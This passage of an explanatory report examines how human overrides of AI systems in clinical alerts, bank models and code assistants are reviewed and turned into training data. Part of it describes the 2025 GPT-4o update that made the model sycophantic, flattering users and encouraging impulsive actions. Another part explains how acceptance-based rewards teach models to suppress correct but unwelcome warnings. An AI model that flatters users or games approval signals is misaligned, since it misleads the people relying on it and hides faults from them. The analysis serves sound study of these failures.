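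Results for one analyst are much less certain. If an analyst made 25 of those upgrades and the model's 4% estimate was correct every time, the chance of no defaults would still be 36%. If the analyst's 1% estimate was correct, the chance would be 78%. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Selective labels are a problem here too, because a downgrade may lead the bank to refuse the loan.

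When a bank replaces a model, carrying over past overrides could count the same fact twice, because analysts may have overridden the old model for ignoring a fact that the new one includes. The EBA says banks should generally include past overrides when matching a model's predictions to actual default rates. If the old overrides are missing or no longer fit, the bank should make an adjustment and add a safety margin for the uncertainty.

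The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Under its guide to internal models (2026), these banks should analyse overrides every year and set thresholds that trigger an investigation. They should also decide who will fix each fault and by when, and track the repair. Mayo Clinic had a gap at this step because it lacked a clear owner for each alert.

### How independent the reviewer is

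A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion may lean towards it, or may reject it because it came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that already carried a first reader's marks. The first reader was either an AI system or another radiologist, chosen at random. The researchers also decided at random whether to reveal which it was.

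The reviewers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the marks and 13.6% when they did not. For errors of the same kind, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. But final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% correct) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Reviewers also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI.

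These results support telling reviewers where an opinion came from. They do not measure the effect of seeing an opinion versus seeing none, because every reviewer saw the first reader's marks. The London arbiters and the additional reviewers in Aberdeen also saw the AI's marks. To measure that effect, a study would have to ask some reviewers for their own answer before showing them the disagreement.

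Knowing the outcome can also make a reviewer more likely to call an earlier decision a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewed Swiss mammograms from women who developed cancer between screenings, and judged that 31.1% of the cancers had potentially been missed. According to the paper, such figures depend heavily on whether reviewers work blind or with full information.

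A company that reviews complaints about its own model can inspect the model directly and compare complaints from many customers. But it has a financial reason to blame the user, especially if admitting a fault would mean an expensive repair or a lost contract. There seems to be little published evidence on how vendors handle this conflict. All three of the 2026 screening studies described above have authors from the company that made the AI system. In Aberdeen, a secure workspace kept the analysis separate from the vendor.

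An organisation's own reviewers can have a similar conflict if they built the system. The ECB expects banks to use a separate validation team with its own access to the data, and to take unresolved disputes as high as the management body. The separation is incomplete for overrides, because validators may also consider analysis by the unit that monitors the models. A hospital could do this on a smaller scale by asking clinicians who did not design an alert to judge some of the complaints about it.

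### Reviewing everything or taking a sample

The best argument for reading every override is that a serious fault may produce only one useful comment, as in the case of the surgical patient on carvedilol. A team that reads a random 10% of comments has a 90% chance of missing a fault that one person reports, and a 59% chance of missing one that five people report. A team that reads every comment each day also finds new faults sooner.

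Reading a comment is much quicker than judging the case behind it. Boston users left about 440 override comments per working day over the 41 months, and the team spends an average of one hour a day on them, or about eight seconds each. It sets aside another 30 minutes a day for closer clinical review when needed, which is enough for three cases if checking a chart takes ten minutes. A team that tried to judge all 440 cases would either need far more staff or do the work badly.

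Random sampling is also the better way to estimate how often overrides are justified. A team that investigates only angry comments will find a high rate of faults because it has picked the cases most likely to contain them. A random sample of 400 overrides would normally give the share that were justified to within about 5 percentage points, even if the log contained hundreds of thousands. The sample would have to include overrides without comments, and finding missed errors would take a separate sample of accepted outputs.

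A simple random sample can miss rules that rarely fire. Aaron and colleagues avoided this by sampling within each rule, which let them examine all 120 rules while reading only 13% of the comments. Organisations whose systems handle many similar cases could reasonably skim every comment for urgent faults and adjudicate a random sample from each rule or model version. EU banking law also allows sampling for loans to individuals and small businesses. Article 173 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to review a representative sample of these loans at least once a year.

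## How overrides become training data

A reviewer can work out what a single override means by reading its comment, but a training method has to handle thousands at once, so developers choose in advance how to interpret them. They have four main options. Suppose a system recommends 10 mg of an SGLT2 inhibitor for the heart failure patient, and the clinician prescribes 5 mg.

| Route | What developers store | What the model learns | What this assumes about the operator |
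|---|---|---|---|
| New label | The case, with 5 mg as the answer | To answer 5 mg in similar cases | The operator was right |
| Preference pair | The case, with 5 mg preferred to 10 mg | To score 5 mg above 10 mg | The operator compared the two and chose the better one |
| Edit | The change from 10 mg to 5 mg | How this user or clinic likes outputs changed | The change reflects a lasting preference |
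| Reward | A number for the response | To produce outputs that people accept | People accept outputs because they are good |

### Labels and preference pairs

The simplest way to train on an override is to use the correction as a label. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review article, recommends that hospitals collect clinicians' responses on "accept/override" dashboards because this "turns false alerts into training data". But a dismissed alert is false only if the clinician was right. In the invented example of 10,000 outputs, 40% of the new labels would be wrong. A rejection without a replacement usually provides no label.

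A preference pair keeps the rejected output as well as the correction. Developers use such pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate model that estimates the reward for each possible action, and then train the policy to choose actions with high estimated rewards. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*) are the rewards for two actions, then

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)])).

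Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its probability is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 clinicians refer a certain kind of patient to a cardiologist and 30 start the drug, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in favour of referral.

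In this basic form, the model assumes that everyone judges by the same reward and that disagreement is random error. Even if the 30 clinicians who start the drug know more about heart failure than the other 70, their choices only narrow the gap in estimated reward between starting the drug and not starting it.

The formula also requires two actions to compare. After a rejection, the log may contain both the recommendation and what the clinician did instead. After an acceptance, nobody knows what the clinician would otherwise have done, so Singh and colleagues pair the recommendation with a default action, which is someone's guess at what would have happened without the advice.

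Preference data usually comes from paid annotators who choose between two answers from the same model. Overrides have an advantage over this method because a clinician's alternative may be something the model would never have proposed.

### Edits as a guide to preferences

Developers can learn more from a modification than from a rejection. If a clinician changes a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, the edit suggests that the recommendation was nearly right but the dose was too high. If the same edit keeps appearing, developers can infer what a user or clinic prefers and apply it to new cases. That inference can fail when the edit depended on the case. If clinicians halved the dose only for frail patients, a model that learned a general preference for low doses would recommend too little for everyone else.

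The stage at which developers capture an edit also matters. GitHub built a Copilot model to predict a programmer's next edit and first trained it on pull requests, the finished code changes that programmers submit for review. The model was too cautious with unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the final state of the code, but not the order of the edits or the attempts that programmers abandoned. They also contain almost no examples where the right choice was to leave the code alone.

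GitHub then recorded editing sessions by employee volunteers. The model trained on these sessions was the first to beat the ordinary models, and a small set of high-quality edits worked better than a larger, less carefully selected set. GitHub is also exploring a version that adapts to each programmer's habits. That seems reasonable for coding style, where programmers can legitimately differ, but adapting to a clinician's habits when suggesting drug doses would be much riskier because those habits may be mistakes.

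### Five kinds of override

Singh and colleagues use their five causes of overrides to decide which part of the system each override should change.

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't show it | The patient information that the system uses |
| Judgement | An experienced internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
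| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing, so developers leave the override out of training |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about the clinic's rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

A capability override can also prompt the system to offer help. For the nurse practitioner, the system could add that the kidney and potassium results are within the safe range, suggest a dosing schedule and set a date for the next blood test.

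A classifier estimates the type of override from what the clinician did instead, their earlier overrides, how skilled colleagues respond to the same recommendation, and any reason code. A clinician who rejects heart failure drugs for every patient may lack confidence in that area, while one who rejects a drug for a single patient more likely knows something about that patient.

The classifier assigns a probability to each type, because many overrides fit more than one. Judgement overrides count fully towards the reward model, capability overrides count less, and workflow overrides don't count. But the classifier needs the reward model and the skill estimates, and both depend on the classifier. According to the paper, it has not been established whether training all three together settles on a stable answer.

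The paper also makes the reward depend on how the organisation gets paid. A clinic that charges for each visit earns money from a cardiology referral, so its clinicians may refer more often, and its log will include those extra referrals. Singh and colleagues argue that overrides are better training data when insurers pay for results, such as controlled blood pressure. They have an interest in that conclusion because they work at the company Altitude and developed their framework in a deployment with contracts of this kind.

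### When an unskilled majority outvotes good advice

Suppose starting the drug is the right choice, but 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient because they don't feel able to start it. A reward model that weights all the clinicians equally learns to score referral higher, and the system may stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. They consider it most dangerous for complex treatments that guidelines support but many clinicians lack the confidence to start, because those are the cases where good advice could help most.

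Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × skill.

Skill runs from 0 to 1 and applies to one area of medicine, such as heart failure. β₀ is the weight of a clinician with no skill in the area, and β₁ controls how much skill adds to that weight. The paper gives no value for either and reports no empirical test.

The simplified weighted vote below, which is not from the paper, shows how much the choice of β₀ can matter. The 35 clinicians who override each have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept each have a skill of 0.9, and β₁ is 1.

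| Weight of each clinician | 15 acceptances | 35 overrides | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 for everyone | 15 | 35 | Override |
| 0.1 + skill | 15 | 10.5 | Acceptance |
| 0.5 + skill | 21 | 24.5 | Override |

Acceptance wins the vote only if β₀ is below 0.325. A Bradley-Terry model that used these weights for this one choice would give the same result as the vote, because the reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals. The gap would be 0.36 in favour of the drug when β₀ is 0.1, and 0.15 against it when β₀ is 0.5.

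The paper's formulas may favor acceptance more than this vote does, because skill appears in them twice. Greater skill makes a clinician's choice depend more strongly on the reward gap and gives their record more weight in training. If developers apply both, they in effect square the weights. Acceptance then wins 29.4 to 17.15 when β₀ is 0.5, and loses only if β₀ is above about 1.13.

The framework is robust to suppression bias only if developers choose suitable weights and know which clinicians are skilled, though Singh and colleagues call it "robust to suppression bias by construction". A very low β₀ discards most of what junior clinicians know, including facts they learned from the patient, unless the classifier recognises that their overrides are about context.

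Giving skilled clinicians more weight can also amplify a bias they share. If experienced doctors override a recommendation more often, without a medical reason, when the patient is from a minority group, the model will learn to treat those patients differently. The paper acknowledges this risk and says the framework needs a fairness constraint before anyone uses it at scale.

### Deciding who is skilled

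In the vote, the skill scores are given. In a real deployment, developers have to estimate them, and the paper proposes doing so in two alternating steps:

1. Keep the reward model fixed and measure how well it predicts each clinician's responses. The better the prediction, the higher the clinician's skill score.
2. Keep the skill scores fixed and retrain the reward model with the new weights.

This is circular, because clinicians earn a high skill score by agreeing with the model that their own responses help to train. Suppose the first round gives all 50 clinicians equal weight. The reward model learns to prefer referral, and so predicts the responses of the 35 overriders well and those of the other 15 badly. If the skill scores swap as a result, the method worsens the error it was meant to correct, and the next vote goes 35 to 4.5 against the drug, even with the favourable β₀ of 0.1.

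The paper's starting conditions make this less likely but don't rule it out. For the first four to eight weeks, the recommendations come from guidelines, and the initial skill scores reflect credentials and experience. But the overrides have equal weight during that period, and the initial scores are meant to change quickly as data arrive.

Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose to validate the reward model against patient outcomes. They leave outcomes out of the training formulas and use them afterwards to test the model on cases set aside from training. If the actions the model scores higher go with worse outcomes, developers reject the model and start again, relying more on the initial skill scores.

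An outside check is necessary, but this one is hard to carry out. Clinicians may refer their sickest patients, and referral would then be associated with more hospital stays even if it were the better choice. The paper names statistical methods that adjust for such differences but doesn't develop them, and they generally can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Some outcomes will also be missing because patients get care elsewhere or change insurers.

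Even with perfect records, the check needs many patients. Suppose 10% of patients like the one in the example would be hospitalised within a year, and the drug cuts that share by 26%, to 7.4%. A randomised trial would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A network of 50 clinicians might take a long time to see that many suitable patients.

### Acceptances that nobody checked

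Records of overrides and acceptances can be misleading training data when users reject good advice because they lack skill, or accept bad advice without reading it. Suppose 30% of clinicians accept a recommendation without reading it, and 70% of those who do read it reject it. The acceptance rate is then 51% (the 30% who didn't read it, plus the 21% who read it and accepted it). A reward model trained on these decisions would learn a slight preference for advice that most clinicians who read it rejected.

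The skill scores may not identify clinicians who accept recommendations without reading them. If a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations, a model that already favours those recommendations can easily predict their choices, so they could score as highly skilled. Singh and colleagues expect outcomes to expose such clinicians eventually. Until then, their acceptances count as much as informed ones and push the model towards whatever it already recommends.

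The paper suggests starting with low weights and looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. Little variation is a sensible reason to look more closely at a clinician, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a clinician with straightforward patients may be right to accept nearly everything.

### Outcomes that the warning changed

A warning can change what happens to a patient, so retraining the model on patient outcomes instead of clinicians' opinions of its warnings can introduce bias, as Liley and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

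In a hypothetical example, 40% of patients with a certain pattern of test results would die with ordinary care, and 10% with extra care. A model predicts a 40% risk, so doctors provide extra care, and 10% die. Developers retrain the model on these records, and it predicts a 10% risk. Doctors then stop providing extra care, deaths return to 40%, and after the next retraining the model predicts 40% again.

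The predictions can also stabilize if doctors give more extra care as the score rises. Suppose a score of 30% leads to enough extra care to cut the risk by 30%, a score of 20% leads to enough to cut it by 20%, and so on. Repeated retraining then converges on a score of about 29%, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.286) = 0.286. This matches the death rate in the records, so the model looks accurate. But the risk without extra care is still 40%, so a hospital that used the score to decide who could go without that care would underestimate the danger.

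Liley and colleagues discuss one solution, which is to give no score to a random group of patients. These patients' outcomes then show the risk without the model's influence, but the patients lose any benefit the warning would have brought.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining with real intensive care records. In one simulation, only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%. The simulation also let up to 1% of patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk die of neglect, which may account for some of the decline in performance.

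Excluding patients whose care had changed, or marking them in the data, did not fully fix the problem. The figures also depend on the simulated conditions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, after one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged.

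One model can also distort another's training data. In a second simulation by Vaid and colleagues, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a sudden kidney injury. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries also prevents some of these deaths, leaving records of patients who looked likely to die but survived. When 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings led doctors to prevent the injury, a new death-prediction model trained on the resulting records correctly left 58% of survivors unflagged, compared with 63% if nobody had used the kidney model.

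### False alarms that come true

When a warning prompts someone to prevent the predicted harm, it looks like a false alarm in the records. A wrong prediction can also look correct if acting on it causes the predicted outcome. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and switches from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. Developers then retrain the model on a record in which its wrong prediction appears correct.

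Adam and colleagues simulated a worst case in which a patient died whenever a doctor believed a false alarm. The false alarm rate of a model trained on 100 records rose from 20% to 45.6% after it learned from only 30 new ones. With 1,000 original records, the rate was 19.2% after 20 new ones. Twenty records are too few to show much, but the rate of another model with 1,000 original records rose only from 5% to 5.1% after 440 new ones. Training on many records before deployment therefore seems to give some protection against this increase.

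Overrides protect the training data here. If a doctor doubts a false alarm and continues treatment, the patient may survive, and the record will then correctly show that the prediction was wrong. In the simulations, false alarms increased more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to compare two ways of halving the false alarms that reach the records. In one, the model had a false alarm rate of 20%, and a random half of its false alarms did no harm, as if people had caught them. In the other, a more cautious model had a false alarm rate of 10%, and nobody caught any. The first model deteriorated less than the second.

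Developers may not notice the deterioration because they often test a retrained model on the same corrupted records, where it appears stable or improving. The corrupted records are also hard to find. On a set of credit data, none of the three detection methods the researchers tried did better than chance. The researchers recommend recording clinicians' opinions before and immediately after they see the model's prediction, for a random fraction of patients. Developers can then see how much the model influenced the decision and exclude unreliable cases from retraining.

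The effect appears to be smaller in at least one real hospital. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, a system that warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that a patient may deteriorate. They used surveys and chart reviews to follow 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

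The researchers used these observations to choose realistic values for a retraining simulation. They estimate that each retraining would change the model's ability to rank patients by less than 2%, although the changes add up. Removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the training data may reduce the damage, since the alert may be the reason they stayed well.

Leaving the model alone can also make its predictions worse, because patients and hospitals change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. Over six simulated years, the chance of ranking a pair of patients correctly averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining CHARTwatch could still make sense if the hospital removes the affected records and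 the gain from newer data is larger than the loss.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

Developers can train on a chatbot user's "thumbs down" much as they would on a rejection, although the click doesn't override the answer, which is already on the user's screen. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

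The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

User ratings can be a useful signal and still make a model more flattering. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if ratings make up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more common.

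OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users rate an answer long before they find out whether it was good advice.

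Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions, then began withdrawing it within days. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

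### Dropping disputed labels or settling them by majority

The testers' objections had little effect because far more evidence contradicted them. Minority views in a training set are similarly lost when developers resolve disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 60 of 100 clinicians would treat a certain kind of patient and 40 would not. A model trained on all 100 responses can learn that support for treatment is about 60%. If developers replace the responses with the majority answer, the model is trained only on "treat" and learns to predict it with near certainty.

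A majority vote is useful when most people know the answer and a few have clicked the wrong button. It fails when the minority knows something the others don't, as with the 15 clinicians who could start the heart failure drug. It also gives an arbitrary answer when people want different things. GitHub found that some programmers thought Copilot's edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted them to appear immediately and continuously. GitHub has mostly shipped one default that suits most people, with some settings that users can change.

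Developers can also drop disputed cases from training. For a recent version of its edit model, GitHub used language models to filter out "ambiguous or low-signal samples" so that Copilot would make fewer unhelpful suggestions. The new version did better in tests with users, but GitHub also made several other changes, so the results don't show how much the filter helped. They also don't show what it removed.

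There is good reason to remove records that are merely noisy, such as a rejection the software logged because the programmer answered the phone. But removing cases on which careful people disagree leaves the model with no examples of that disagreement, so it has to extrapolate from easy cases, possibly with too much confidence.

Developers who drop contested cases from the test set as well as the training data hide the resulting errors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are clear and 200 are contested, and later outcomes show the model was right on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the contested ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 cases is 88%, but developers who removed the contested cases would report 95%.

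Developers can avoid much of this loss by storing every response along with the operator's role and reason, and training on the proportions instead of a single answer. Storing the responses separately also lets developers reconsider later whose judgement should count. If they keep only the majority answer, nobody can find out later that the 15 clinicians who disagreed were the ones with experience of the drug.

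## Systems that stop suggesting what people reject

A model that never saw disputed cases in training still gives an answer when one comes up, but overrides can also have a more drastic effect, *suppression*, in which a system stops showing a kind of output because people rejected it in the past. Users often want this. A programmer who rejects four out of five suggestions, for example, spends a lot of time reading code they don't need.

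Developers can add a separate filter that predicts which outputs people will reject and hides them, or train the model itself to produce no output when acceptance is unlikely.

### Filters that predict a rejection

An early version of GitHub Copilot filtered requests for suggestions before sending them to the language model. Parth Thakkar, in *copilot internals*, took apart the extension that programmers install and found a small statistical model that scores each request using 11 features, including the programming language, whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raises the score and a closing bracket lowers it, probably because code that ends in a closing bracket is more likely to be complete. By default, Copilot doesn't send requests that score below 15%, so the programmer sees no suggestion. The filter does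 not seem to apply when programmers open a separate panel to ask for suggestions. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimates the chance of acceptance, though they don't know what GitHub trained the model to predict.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) designed a more elaborate filter using two weeks of Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions. Before Copilot generates anything, one model estimates how likely the programmer is to accept a suggestion. If that estimate is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it.

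On test data, a cautious version of the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. An aggressive version would have hidden 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The table applies these percentages to 10,000 suggestions, assuming the test set's acceptance rate of 22.5%.

| Per 10,000 suggestions | No filter | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
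|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shown | 10,000 | 7,470 | 4,710 |
| Accepted | 2,250 | 2,116 | 1,790 |
| Rejected | 7,750 | 5,354 | 2,920 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The aggressive filter is right about more than nine in ten of the suggestions it hides, yet it loses a fifth of those that programmers would have accepted. (The paper puts its acceptance rate at 45.6% and expects that to be an overestimate. The paper's formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

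Whether a suggestion is worth showing also depends on how much time it could save. Let *V* be the time it takes to read the suggestion, *W* the time to write the code by hand, and *E* the time to edit the suggestion after accepting it. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, and the suggestion appears instantly, showing it takes *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, while hiding it takes *W*. Showing it therefore saves time when

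*p* > *V* / (*W* − *E*).

A suggestion that takes 3 seconds to read and 5 to edit, and replaces 20 seconds of typing, saves time on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 20%. For a longer one that takes 6 seconds to read and 5 to edit, and replaces 65 seconds of typing, the threshold is 10%. A fixed cut-off of 15% would hide the longer suggestion at a 12% chance of acceptance, even though showing it would save time. Mozannar and colleagues derived a rule of this kind but couldn't apply it fully because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in reading times, so their filter uses only the chance of acceptance.

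Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends heavily on what they are doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting their responses from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't contain such labels, so a filter can't use them.

Filters are attractive because developers can add them without retraining the model that writes the suggestions. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) reports that the company, which makes code editors, raised acceptance and reduced cancellations this way. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later live test at the same company, in which filters raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. But the share of code that the tool wrote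 fell by 10% to 14%. With fewer than 300 users per language, this fall could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the filters hid some useful suggestions.

A higher acceptance rate may not be entirely due to the filter. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that blocked 35% of requests over four months of real use, while acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Assuming one suggestion per request, filtering alone could have raised the rate to at most 28.3% (18.4/0.65), even if programmers would have rejected every blocked suggestion. Something else must have changed too, perhaps who was using the tool or how they responded to seeing fewer suggestions.

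### Hiding medical alerts

The same approach looks promising for hospital alerts because doctors override so many of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a model on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a hospital in Taiwan. The model predicted whether the physician would accept an alert, using inputs such as the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity. Given one accepted alert and one rejected alert, it ranked the accepted one higher 94% of the time.

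The model predicts rejections impressively well, but it may not be accurate enough to use for hiding alerts. When it predicted a rejection, it was right 82% of the time, so physicians would have accepted about 18 of every 100 alerts it silenced. Because the model uses the physician's identity, two doctors who prescribe the same drug for the same diagnosis could also get different warnings. A doctor who habitually dismisses alerts would see fewer of them, and would miss some that a more careful colleague would have acted on.

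Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, tested a filter in live use at a New York hospital system. Reminders that a patient was due for a shingles vaccine led to an order only about 5% of the time, and the filter hid some of them. Each day it scored the next day's appointments, relying most on each clinician's past responses to the reminder, and aimed to hide the reminder for the lower-scoring half. The researchers exempted patients' first primary care visits.

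The filter was on in alternate weeks for six weeks. With it on, the weekly number of reminders fell from 6,124 to 3,541, while vaccine orders barely changed (326 a week, against 331 with it off). That is a good result for clinicians tired of the reminder, but three weeks in each condition are too few to rule out that the filter reduced orders by several per cent. The filter also tended to hide the reminder from clinicians who usually ignored it, and their patients may be the most likely to miss the vaccine.

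A model can instead predict whether the prescription is wrong, rather than whether the doctor will object to the alert. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review of ten studies, five of the models predicted prescription errors and two predicted users' responses. Predicting errors avoids counting a doctor's impatience as evidence that an alert is unnecessary, but it requires reliable records of which prescriptions were mistakes. Systems that use prescribers' responses to learn which alerts to hide are feasible in single-site studies, according to the 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

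### Training a model to stay silent

Jackson and colleagues considered a separate filter for Cursor Tab but chose to train the model itself, because it had already learned a detailed representation of the code. Their method needs only a reward for each response, not a separate estimate of the chance of acceptance.

If an accepted suggestion earns *A*, a rejected one costs *B*, and silence earns 0, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

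*pA* − (1 − *p*)*B*,

which is positive when *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). Cursor's illustrative values of 0.75 and 0.25 give the 25% threshold from the earlier example. Developers who wanted a quieter tool could set both values to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

If the model shows a suggestion with probability *s*, its average reward is *s*(*p* − 0.25), so training raises *s* where *p* is above 25% and lowers it where *p* is below. The method needs data on how users respond to the current model, so Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day. In 2025, when Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

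The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures relate to the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. Rejected suggestions would fall by 30%, from 700 to 487, so programmers would get as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

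GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 versions of Copilot's next-edit model, each compared with the version then in use. The last column below is based on the same assumption about requests.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
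| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Withholding suggestions seems not to have reduced the total number accepted in May, but it may have reduced it slightly in November. The April version showed more suggestions and still had a higher acceptance rate, so a model can improve without showing fewer suggestions. We can't tell from these figures which suggestions disappeared. If a tool replaced its most valuable suggestions with the same number of trivial ones, the reported total would stay the same.

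Developers can also use training examples to teach a model when not to make a suggestion. Visual Studio Code (2026), Microsoft's code editor, has a feature that suggests jumping to a distant line that needs a related change. In internal testing, the model suggested jumps too often, which distracted programmers even when the suggestions were roughly right. Its training data contained far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping, so the developers rebalanced the data.

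### What acceptance leaves out

Cursor's illustrative reward gives every accepted suggestion the same value. That may be reasonable for finishing a line of code, but a warning that the line exposes customers' passwords is worth much more. If the reward for an accepted warning were 7.5 instead of 0.75, the threshold for showing it would fall to 0.25/7.75, or about 3%. Showing a warning with a 10% chance of acceptance would then have an average reward of 0.525 instead of -0.15, so training would no longer suppress it.

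For the Alabama drug allergy alerts, where doctors overrode 98.9%, an accepted alert would have to be worth about 23 for the average alert to be worth showing. Usage data can't determine whether it is worth that much, so somebody has to decide. Giving all the alerts such a high value would also bring back so many that doctors would again close them by reflex. A hospital would do better to reserve the high value for alerts about reactions that could kill.

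Even with a well-chosen value, the reward depends on whether the user accepts a warning rather than whether the warning is correct. A correct warning that the user dismisses still scores −0.25, so if programmers usually ignore security warnings because they are in a hurry, training teaches the model to stop giving them. Silence always earns 0, whether the code was safe or the model missed a serious fault.

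Rewarding acceptance can also change the form of the suggestions. Suppose each line of a seven-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right. The whole suggestion is then right only 48% of the time. A model rewarded for acceptances can get more of them by offering one line at a time, although the programmer then has to stop and check seven times.

Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 short programming problems. They trained a model on Copilot records to predict acceptance, then used it to rank correct solutions cut off at every possible point. Ideally, the complete solution would rank first. When the model was given the task description and the first one to three lines of the solution, the top-ranked version ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was the first fragment, which might be a single word. The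 bias did not appear when the model was given only the task description. Some of it may also come from Copilot's tendency to make short suggestions, since the ranking model was trained only on Copilot records.

GitHub encountered the problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, so a suggestion that the programmer deletes a minute later counts for little. An early attempt to train the newer model produced long completions padded with comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

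Silence is similarly hard to evaluate in Copilot's code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews, on the principle that "silence is better than noise". GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and whether programmers fix the flagged problems before merging the code. These signals measure the quality of the comments, but they can't distinguish silent reviews of sound code from silent reviews that missed a bug. GitHub also tests the reviewer on code with known issues, which can reveal missed bugs.

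### Why suppression does not correct itself

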